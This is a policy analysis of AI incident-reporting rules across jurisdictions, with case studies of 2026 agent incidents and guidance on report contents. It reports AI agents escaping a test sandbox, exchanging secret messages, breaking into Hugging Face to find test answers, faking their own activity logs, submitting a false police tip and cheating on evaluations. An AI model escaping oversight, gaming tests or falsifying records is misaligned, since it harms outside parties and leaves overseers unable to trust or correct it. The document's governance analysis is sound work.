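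New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. This wording is better than California's "discovering" because a company cannot put off the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation.

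New York also requires a developer to tell the police or a public safety agency within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must still report to the state's AI office within 72 hours. California makes its 15-day duty "subject to" the emergency rule, which leaves some room to argue that a developer that has called the police need not also report to the Office of Emergency Services. That would be an odd result, and a careful company would report to both.

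The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls this office DIGIT. Every three months, large developers also send it summaries of internal-use risk through a confidential channel. It can share these summaries and the incident reports with other agencies, and it must publish its first anonymised report in January 2028. It can also write rules, including ones that require more information after an incident. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims cannot sue under the Act.

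Matias and Zhang object that the computing-power threshold in New York's law doesn't reflect how much autonomy an AI agent has, what tools it can use or where it is deployed, so the law doesn't cover a small model acting freely inside a company's systems. They also point out that a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't see what happens to the copies and can only report what it hears about. They would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, which would make the law more like the EU's duty on deployers. The criticism is fair, but a large developer is still the right organisation to ask about agents it runs on its own servers.

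### The US federal government

In a statement to Axios on 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the Trump administration's term for AI, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the demand to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had acted on government systems without authorisation. In one case, a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website.

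The force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement gave no enforcement mechanism or penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" supplies neither (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that depends on federal contracts or goodwill has good reason to comply anyway. But a demand in a press statement is much weaker than a statute, since a developer that disagrees about what counts as an incident has no definition to consult and may face no legal consequence.

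At its first formal meeting a few days later, the force asked Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sees these moves as the start of a common vocabulary. Michael's process will have to settle questions that the October statement left open, such as which official receives a report and who else may read it.

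The day after that meeting, the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. Notifying the government is one of its ten practices, along with coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly.

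Under the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, a "control incident" happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so breaks the limits its operator has set. The action doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking. An unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to a stranger can qualify. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the guidance treats the action as instructed and the attack as an ordinary security matter. A "control near-miss" is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

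This threshold is much lower than California's or New York's, and of the American arrangements it comes closest to the near-miss reporting that aviation relies on. It is still unsettled. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work, and they do not quite agree on the definition of a control incident. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which would exclude an agent that breaks its limits inside a sealed test environment, but the guidance includes that case. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work for the institute.

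*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law to replace differing state rules. California and New York have both prepared for one. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and need not report to California unless that standard requires it. A developer that makes this declaration and then violates the federal standard also violates SB 53, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose to rely on it. The October practices are a poor candidate for designation because they cover agents acting without instructions and would miss a person who uses a model to make a weapon.

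### China and South Korea

In China, Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services requires a provider that finds illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. If the provider finds a user breaking the law with its service, it must warn or cut off the user, keep the records and report the violation. The Measures don't say how many days a provider has to report. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

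Illegal content includes political speech that the government forbids, which no Western regime treats as an AI incident. But an agent that escapes its limits without producing illegal content does not trigger Article 14. It might trigger China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. If an incident is serious enough, these rules give operators of critical information infrastructure one hour to report it and most other network operators four hours. Both deadlines are shorter than any in the EU Code or the two state laws, but they apply to damage to networks and data, whatever the cause, and not specifically to model behavior.

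South Korea's frontier rules focus on risk management rather than individual incident reports. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a set amount of training computation to build a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can therefore check whether a company is prepared, but the article sets no fixed deadline for reporting a particular incident.

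Most other countries have weaker reporting rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22% of the provisions it examined, on incident reporting and three related subjects, were in binding law. Reporting duties usually use channels built for other purposes and apply to the deployer, platform or supervised firm, not the model's developer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

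### Voluntary channels between companies

A report to a government does not automatically reach other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about frontier risks with each other. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tested it. They share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways round a model's safeguards; threats, such as likely attackers; and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

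The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reports that the Forum's voluntary information-sharing channel has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but does not describe any. No regulator takes part yet. The Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like this one, because a broad legal duty to report them would overwhelm officials with reports and make companies wary of talking to each other. It also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis.

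The Forum's members would have to meet any stricter rules, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The worry about volume is reasonable. The argument about analysis is weaker, since the EU Code already allows a provider to report what it knows and explain the cause later. If near misses stay within the Forum, the public authority learns about them only when a company chooses to disclose them.

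Companies can also set their own deadlines, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and both states can penalise them for not following it. A disclosure deadline written into that framework therefore becomes enforceable, which may discourage some companies from making precise commitments.

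### The official regimes compared

| Regime and who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU**, Article 55 and Code of Practice: providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
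| **California**, SB 53: frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in emergencies | 15 days; 24 hours in emergencies | Exempt from public-records law | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| **New York**, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027: frontier developers | The same four kinds of event as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a safety agency in emergencies | 72 hours; 24 hours in emergencies | Office may share reports with other agencies; its public report is anonymised | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
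| **US task force**: AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Federal officials, through a process still in design | Immediately | Not settled | None specified |
| **US voluntary practices**: organisations training or testing agents | Control incidents and near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | The guidance creates no legal protection | None |
| **China**, Interim Measures: providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content or illegal use | Relevant authorities | No fixed number of days | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
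| **South Korea**, AI Basic Act: companies above a computing threshold | None; the company submits results of its risk management | Science ministry | None for single incidents | Not specific to incidents | Fine for ignoring an order to correct |

### What differs most for a company subject to all of them

The deadlines vary widely. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent and a person in Europe dies as a result. At noon on Monday 1 February 2027, the developer has good reason to believe this happened. It should tell federal officials at once. If the agent is still running and could kill someone else, the developer must tell the police or a safety agency by noon on Tuesday. It must report to New York's office by noon on Thursday, to the AI Office by 11 February and to California by 16 February. A company that prepares for New York's deadline should also be able to meet those of the AI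 Office and California.

The regimes differ more in what triggers a report, and the same event can be urgent under one and not reportable under another. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a provider that has signed the EU Code has five days to report it, and the federal task force expects an immediate report. California and New York don't require one. If a chatbot's medical advice contributes to one user's death in France, the EU provider has ten days to report it. Neither California's nor New York's definition covers the death, and it is not a control incident because the model was answering a question, as its operator intended. If an agent escapes a test environment and does no damage, the federal guidance calls for a report, while the states require one only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

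California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law, but the exemption may not cover reports of less serious events. A cautious company might send every report to every authority, which would be simple and would give regulators more information, but journalists could then obtain its voluntary reports of near misses on request.

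## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 fared under the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But the agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked an outside company, the kind of event that frontier reporting laws are meant to uncover. Several other agent incidents became public over the following months, and hardly any clearly triggered a legal duty to report.

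### The Hugging Face break-in

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a powerful unreleased model. They escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

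Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. On 16 July it announced that it had detected a serious breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. The public did not learn whose agent it was until five days later, on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI noticed irregular activity among its agents as early as May. It published a full report on 26 August, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an outside investigation whose scope OpenAI had limited.

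### Why California did not require a report

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm on a scale this attack did not reach. The attack could have qualified only as the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring.

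For this fourth kind, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena said that condition was arguably met, because this test was designed to measure hacking. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone. The agents may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. Two weeks after Snow testified, the August investigation's finding came out that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

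The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an attack that cost little and hurt nobody falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control and models that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight. These agents did both and fell short of the definition only in scale. In September, when evidence of faked logs was available, the Office still told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

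Reasonable lawyers could disagree about each of these conditions, and a developer has to report an incident only once it is sure that all of them are met. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to judge whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater risk to the public, so the law should not require developers to answer those questions before they file one.

California set this high bar deliberately. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI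 itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53. By November the state was suing OpenAI over the break-in, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), although SB 53 had not required the company to report it.

If the break-in had qualified, a mandatory report would have been due by 5 August at the latest, and it would have had to contain little more than the summary OpenAI had already published. New York's law would not have covered the break-in any better, and neither would Illinois's. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Illinois law has the same deadline and start date as New York's and essentially the same definition.

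### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act made this incident reportable but may not make future ones reportable. Fischer and Presta set out the contrary reading, under which the attack does not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably did no serious harm to property and breached no fundamental-rights law. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

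The contrary reading is probably better if we consider only the wording of the Act. But OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and a signatory that ignored this would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act. This supports a duty to report for OpenAI in this case, but not for a company that has not signed. Even a signatory might not have to report an incident in which its agents escaped onto the internet but were caught before they entered another company's systems.

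OpenAI also had practical reasons to report. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, sees as a way to make reporting less risky in doubtful cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published ten days after Hennis's piece, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not the episode in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it to talk to each other. Hennis appears to have been mistaken in believing that the report concerned the wiki episode.

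OpenAI also did not file a report on a third episode. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent security researchers made this public in September. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

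OpenAI therefore reported the incident that its victim had announced and did not report the two that became public through journalists and outside researchers. Euractiv suggests that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly, and the Hugging Face attack seems to have been the worst of the three. The same pattern would appear if a company reported only incidents that others already knew about. Three incidents are too few to tell these explanations apart, but the AI Office has reason to ask OpenAI which is correct.

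The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests to Anthropic concern a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

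### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

All of this assumes that the AI Act applies to a model its developer is still testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases.

Their doubt comes from the Act's definitions, which Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reads together:

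- A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market.
- A provider is someone who places a model on the market under its own name or trademark.
- Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use.

On this reading, a developer becomes a provider of a model only when it releases that model. The duties in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents, would start that day. An unreleased model that broke into a company's servers would not legally be a general-purpose AI model, however capable it was.

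The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels interviewed by Soares, is more doubtful. He describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment something goes on sale, and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model before then.

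The exemption makes sense for a research model that stays in the laboratory and affects nobody, which is presumably the case its drafters had in mind. It makes much less sense once the model is acting on another company's servers. The Commission's reading better serves the law's purpose, but the narrow reading is closer to its wording, and a court could adopt either. The narrow reading is strongest for a company's newest and most capable model, which is also the one the authorities know least about. It is weakest when a company tests a model it already sells, because that model is plainly on the market.

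OpenAI's report does not settle whether the company had to report, because it may have done so as a precaution. The AI Office's remedies also fit released models better. Since August it has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but a provider cannot withdraw a model it never put on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should spell out what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

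American state laws handle development somewhat better than EU law. Huxiu's commentary notes that California's SB 53 includes later retraining when it measures the computing power used to train a model, and that Illinois lists development among the activities its law covers. SB 53's incident form also includes a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. In those states, the obstacle to reporting incidents from tests and internal use is the high threshold for harm, whereas the EU law may not apply to them at all.

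This gap is likely to grow. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If AI speeds up a company's own research, the difference between the models it uses internally and those it sells could widen. A reporting rule that applies only after release would then miss the period when the developer understands the model least.

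### Medicare, Philadelphia and the visa forms

Three smaller incidents show how long it can take for a report to reach the people affected.

OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September that one of its models had entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. It must have discovered the breach in about the second week of August, more than seven weeks after it happened. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

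The EU's rules address that mistake by letting a provider send an incomplete report first. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have removed most of the month-long delay, if the breach had counted as a reportable incident. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have shortened the seven weeks before the discovery.

In the second case, in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). On 9 October, Anthropic described its models' unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

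In the third case, a model under test submitted visa applications on a live State Department website. This case also became public through Anthropic's October disclosure.

Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment.

The false tip was a near miss, because an innocent person might have become a murder suspect if a detective had taken it seriously. It did no known harm, so it does not meet any reporting trigger that requires harm, and the visa applications probably do not either. Under guidance that three US agencies published in October, all three cases would be control incidents if the actions count as significant, because in each one a model did something nobody had told it to do. But the guidance is voluntary and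 came out after these events.

### Many agents and many small events

The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, but reporting rules are mostly written for incidents involving one. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, is designed for a single system failing on a single occasion, whereas some of the most serious harm arises when systems react to each other. Its examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up without explicit agreement, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

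The examples are weaker than the argument. Fuel-pricing and share-trading software is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not cover it even if a single system caused the harm. The draft guidance also covers indirect causes, so if two high-risk systems together cause an injury that would not have happened without both, both providers should report it.

The guidance works less well when no single system was necessary for the harm, because its test of causation is whether the harm would probably have happened without the system. Removing any one of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have changed the result little. This is not a problem when one company runs all the agents. But if fifty companies had run them, each could have truthfully said that its own agents made no difference, and none would have had to report. The Commission has not finalised the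 guidance, so it could still fix this by changing the test to whether a system contributed to the harm.

Someone also has to identify whose agents were involved. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Without them, a victim may know that an AI system attacked it but not which developer to tell.

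Harm can also build up over many events that look minor on their own. In an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, state-linked hackers split their work into tasks that each looked innocent and gave them to Claude, Anthropic's model, without revealing their purpose. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft guidance would not have made this attack clearly reportable, because no single task did the damage.

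OpenAI's incidents followed a similar course. In May, its agents used a stranger's website as a message board and appeared on RubyGems. In July, they broke into Hugging Face. A company that judges each event separately could reasonably decide that neither May incident was serious, although together they showed that its agents were repeatedly acting outside their limits. The near-miss data that the Code of Practice requires would not have helped, because companies submit them with the report of a serious incident, too late to prevent it.

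The draft guidance also gives outsiders no structured way to report, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues point out. Independent researchers exposed the RubyGems incident, and Reuters reporters linked OpenAI to the German website. People like them had to publish their findings to be sure a regulator would notice.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting.

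The events of May support GovAI's case best. OpenAI saw irregular activity about two months before Hugging Face announced the breach. According to Huxiu's commentary, investigators found that staff had noticed unusual communication between agents and let training continue. If the company had been required to report this to an authority in May, it would have had to explain why it was continuing the training. The report would have given someone outside the company a chance to object, though officials might have done nothing and the July attack might still have happened.

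Hospital data suggest that a harm threshold discards a lot of information. The percentages that Wei and Heim cite imply more than 80 harmless incidents for each one that did major harm. CSET's criticism of voluntary reporting in health care is a reason to require reports of near misses.

The same hospital figures support the case for a high threshold, because 80 times as many reports would mean far more work for the authority. For AI the ratio could be much higher. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena recount. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, a single round of testing could produce hundreds of reports, and the one that mattered might go unread. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument for keeping near misses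 in voluntary channels. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California makes at the start of implementation, so the state may not be ready for that many reports.

Near misses are also hard to define. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails may have come close to causing harm, or it may only have shown that the sandbox works. It is unclear whether 700 agents acting together count as one incident or 700. Without clear definitions, a company will either report everything or look for reasons to report nothing.

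SB 53's high threshold has not made its definitions clear either. Anyone applying SB 53 must decide what counts as deception and what demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder than deciding whether an agent entered a computer system without permission.

The burden depends mainly on what a report must contain and how soon it is due. Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit many reports periodically, in combined and anonymised form, and send only a simple notice when a full report would interfere with stopping the incident. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the list of reportable events, since some kinds will no longer be worth reporting once everyone understands them. In the EU, signatories of the Code should already be tracking near misses. Hennis notes that the Code requires them to use this information when identifying systemic risks, and to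 reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Sending the AI Office a summary every few months would add little to that work.

Developers should probably have to send a short notice within days whenever an agent acts without permission on a system outside the company's own, whether or not anyone suffered harm. Anything that stays inside the test environment would go into a periodic summary. Developers would not have to make judgements about deception or catastrophe to apply this rule, and it would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, Medicare, the Philadelphia tip and the visa applications. It would also have covered the German website, so an authority could have heard about OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face.

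Near-miss reporting would still depend on the developer noticing the near misses. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by doing fewer or worse assessments. Near-miss reporting has the same weakness, because a developer that barely monitors its agents will have few near misses to report and will look safer than one that monitors them closely. A duty to report near misses therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring.

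## What a report about model behaviour must contain

A report about model behaviour must contain enough detail for the recipient to reproduce the failure, or at least to find it in the provider's records. Without that detail, even a report sent on time can be unusable. An inspector can examine the cable of a fallen lift, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice has no broken part to examine, and it may give a good answer to the next person who asks the same question.

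The amount of detail a report needs depends on its purpose. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems lists several purposes, including early warning of harmful patterns and making providers take responsibility. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on whether a report should explain an incident or only show that it ought to be investigated. A short first notice is enough to start an investigation, but the evidence that would explain the failure can disappear within weeks, so the reporter should save it on the first day, even if nobody has asked for it.

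### What an investigator needs, and who has it

An investigator needs the exact model version and the time of the failure, because the provider may have changed the model since. The investigator also needs the system instructions, which are the text that the provider or deployer puts in front of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users normally don't see this text.

The investigator also needs the original text of the whole conversation, not a screenshot, since earlier messages affect later answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes characters that are invisible on screen but that a model still reads. An attacker can use them to change the model's answer, and a screenshot would leave out the cause. For an agent, the equivalent is a log of every command it gave, every page or file it read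 and every reply from a tool, along with a list of the tools and permissions it had.

Models choose their words partly at random, so the report should state the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and the seed, a number that fixes the starting point. Without these settings, an investigator who gets a different answer cannot tell whether the provider has fixed the fault or the answer changed by chance. The report should also state which safeguards were on, because a harmful answer may mean that a filter failed.

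The report should state how many attempts were made and how many times the failure occurred. "It failed three times" could mean three times out of three or three times out of three thousand. Public incident counts have the same weakness. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses California's records of miles driven to calculate an incident rate for self-driving cars. A reporter can do much the same for a chatbot by also counting the attempts that went well.

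The table shows who typically holds each item when a deployer has set up its own product on a provider's hosted model.

| Item | User | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and time | Time only | Time, and often only a product name | Both |
| System instructions | None | Those it wrote | Those it wrote |
| Conversation or action log | Own messages and visible replies | What its software stores | Fullest record, unless deleted or never stored |
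| Tools and permissions | Accounts the user connected | Tools it set up | Tools it runs itself |
| Randomness settings | None | Those it chose | All |
| Safeguards active | None | Its own | Its own |
| Attempts and recurrence | Own attempts | Cases among its own users | Cases across all customers |

No column is complete, and if the deployer bought the product from a software company that uses another company's model, a fourth party holds part of the record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that even a developer may have to ask the user for some facts, such as browser settings or the programs installed on their computer.

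A reporter who lacks the log can still help the provider find it by sending a conversation ID, which OpenAI lets users attach when they report a problem. For most users, that ID is probably the most useful information they can send.

### Whether a version number identifies a model

A serial number identifies one unit of a physical product, and a batch number identifies the units that a factory made together. A hosted model has neither, because all its customers share the same service. A version number would identify the model precisely if the provider issued a new one after every change that could affect behaviour, but providers do not always do this.

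On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the model began to flatter users excessively. In May 2025, somebody changed the system instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even a precise version number for the underlying model would not have revealed this fault, because it lay in the instructions.

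Two customers can also use different software under the same name on the same day. Chen and colleagues describe engineers who fixed a fault by returning users in certain regions to an earlier version of the software that runs the model. A report therefore has to give the time and region as well as the name, and the provider needs a record of what was running there then. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a log of changes to the training, the instructions and the surrounding code. It would be simpler still if the provider attached an identifier to every answer and changed it whenever any of these parts changed. A user could then copy the identifier into a report without knowing what it meant.

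Even a complete list of changes may not explain a failure. OpenAI suspected that several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the model to flatter users.

### Three kinds of cause and the logs they require

Aviation investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes, from an airline's management decisions down to a pilot's mistake. Ezell and colleagues adapt this method to AI agents and sort the causes into three groups:

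- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools. Investigators need the instructions, the logs of each scaffolding component, the documentation and the record of changes.
- Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a web page with hidden commands or a tool that gives the agent more access than it needs. Investigators need the user's prompts, the outside information the agent read, and the version, state and errors of each tool.
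- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes. It overlooks an input, misinterprets it, chooses the wrong action or carries out the right one badly. Investigators need the model's responses and actions and its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do.

Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" for flaws that an observer can see in an agent's output, without implying that agents think as people do.

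The output alone can mislead. For example, a customer service agent might normally look up a customer's past orders before it gives advice. When too many requests arrive at once, the order system refuses some of them, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who saw only the conversation would blame the model and might ask the provider to retrain it, but the tool's error log would show that the order system needs more capacity.

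Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps help with all three kinds of cause, so a provider that can keep only a few records should start with those. A reasoning trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so an investigator should check it against the agent's actions.

### What the official templates ask for

The European Commission has published a draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's list of 29 criteria, selected from 88 in four existing sources. CSET set out its own proposal in *AI Incidents* in January 2025.

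| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Start and end of the incident, detection, and the day the company knew it was reportable | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates |
| System identity | EU database number, name, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | Name and version (optional) | System card, model card and datasheet |
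| Cause | Free text on what went wrong and the likely cause; root cause in the final report | How the system relates to the incident (mandatory); links to data, model or other systems (optional) | Technical factors and other factors, listed separately |
| Impact | Category of harm and estimated number of users affected | Severity and type of harm (mandatory); numbers and groups affected (optional) | Type of harm and seven severity factors, including frequency |
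| Reproduction | No field | Steps to reproduce (optional) | No separate field |

The Commission's form seems to be based on one for physical products. It has boxes for a batch number and firmware, and one date field still refers to the "manufacturer". It has no box for the conversation, the system instructions, the settings or the number of failures. A provider can include all of these in the free-text description, but it can also fill in every box and leave them out.

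The form also has a field for the number of "users" the incident affected. In an ambulance service, the users are the dispatchers, so a caller who died because the software gave his call too low a priority would not count. The Commission should ask about everyone affected, as the OECD does.

The Commission's form is better for updates because providers can mark a report as initial, follow-up or final and give the expected date of the next one.

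Only seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory, and they don't include the date or the name of the system. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a member of the public may not know which system made a decision. The same minimum would be too low for providers, but Perset and colleagues say authorities can make more criteria mandatory.

CSET's list comes closest to what a report on a behavioural failure needs, because it includes how often the failure happened, which safeguards existed, and near misses as well as harm. The technical documents on the list are less useful because a model card, for example, describes a model's general purpose and test results but not how a particular hospital had set it up on the day of the failure.

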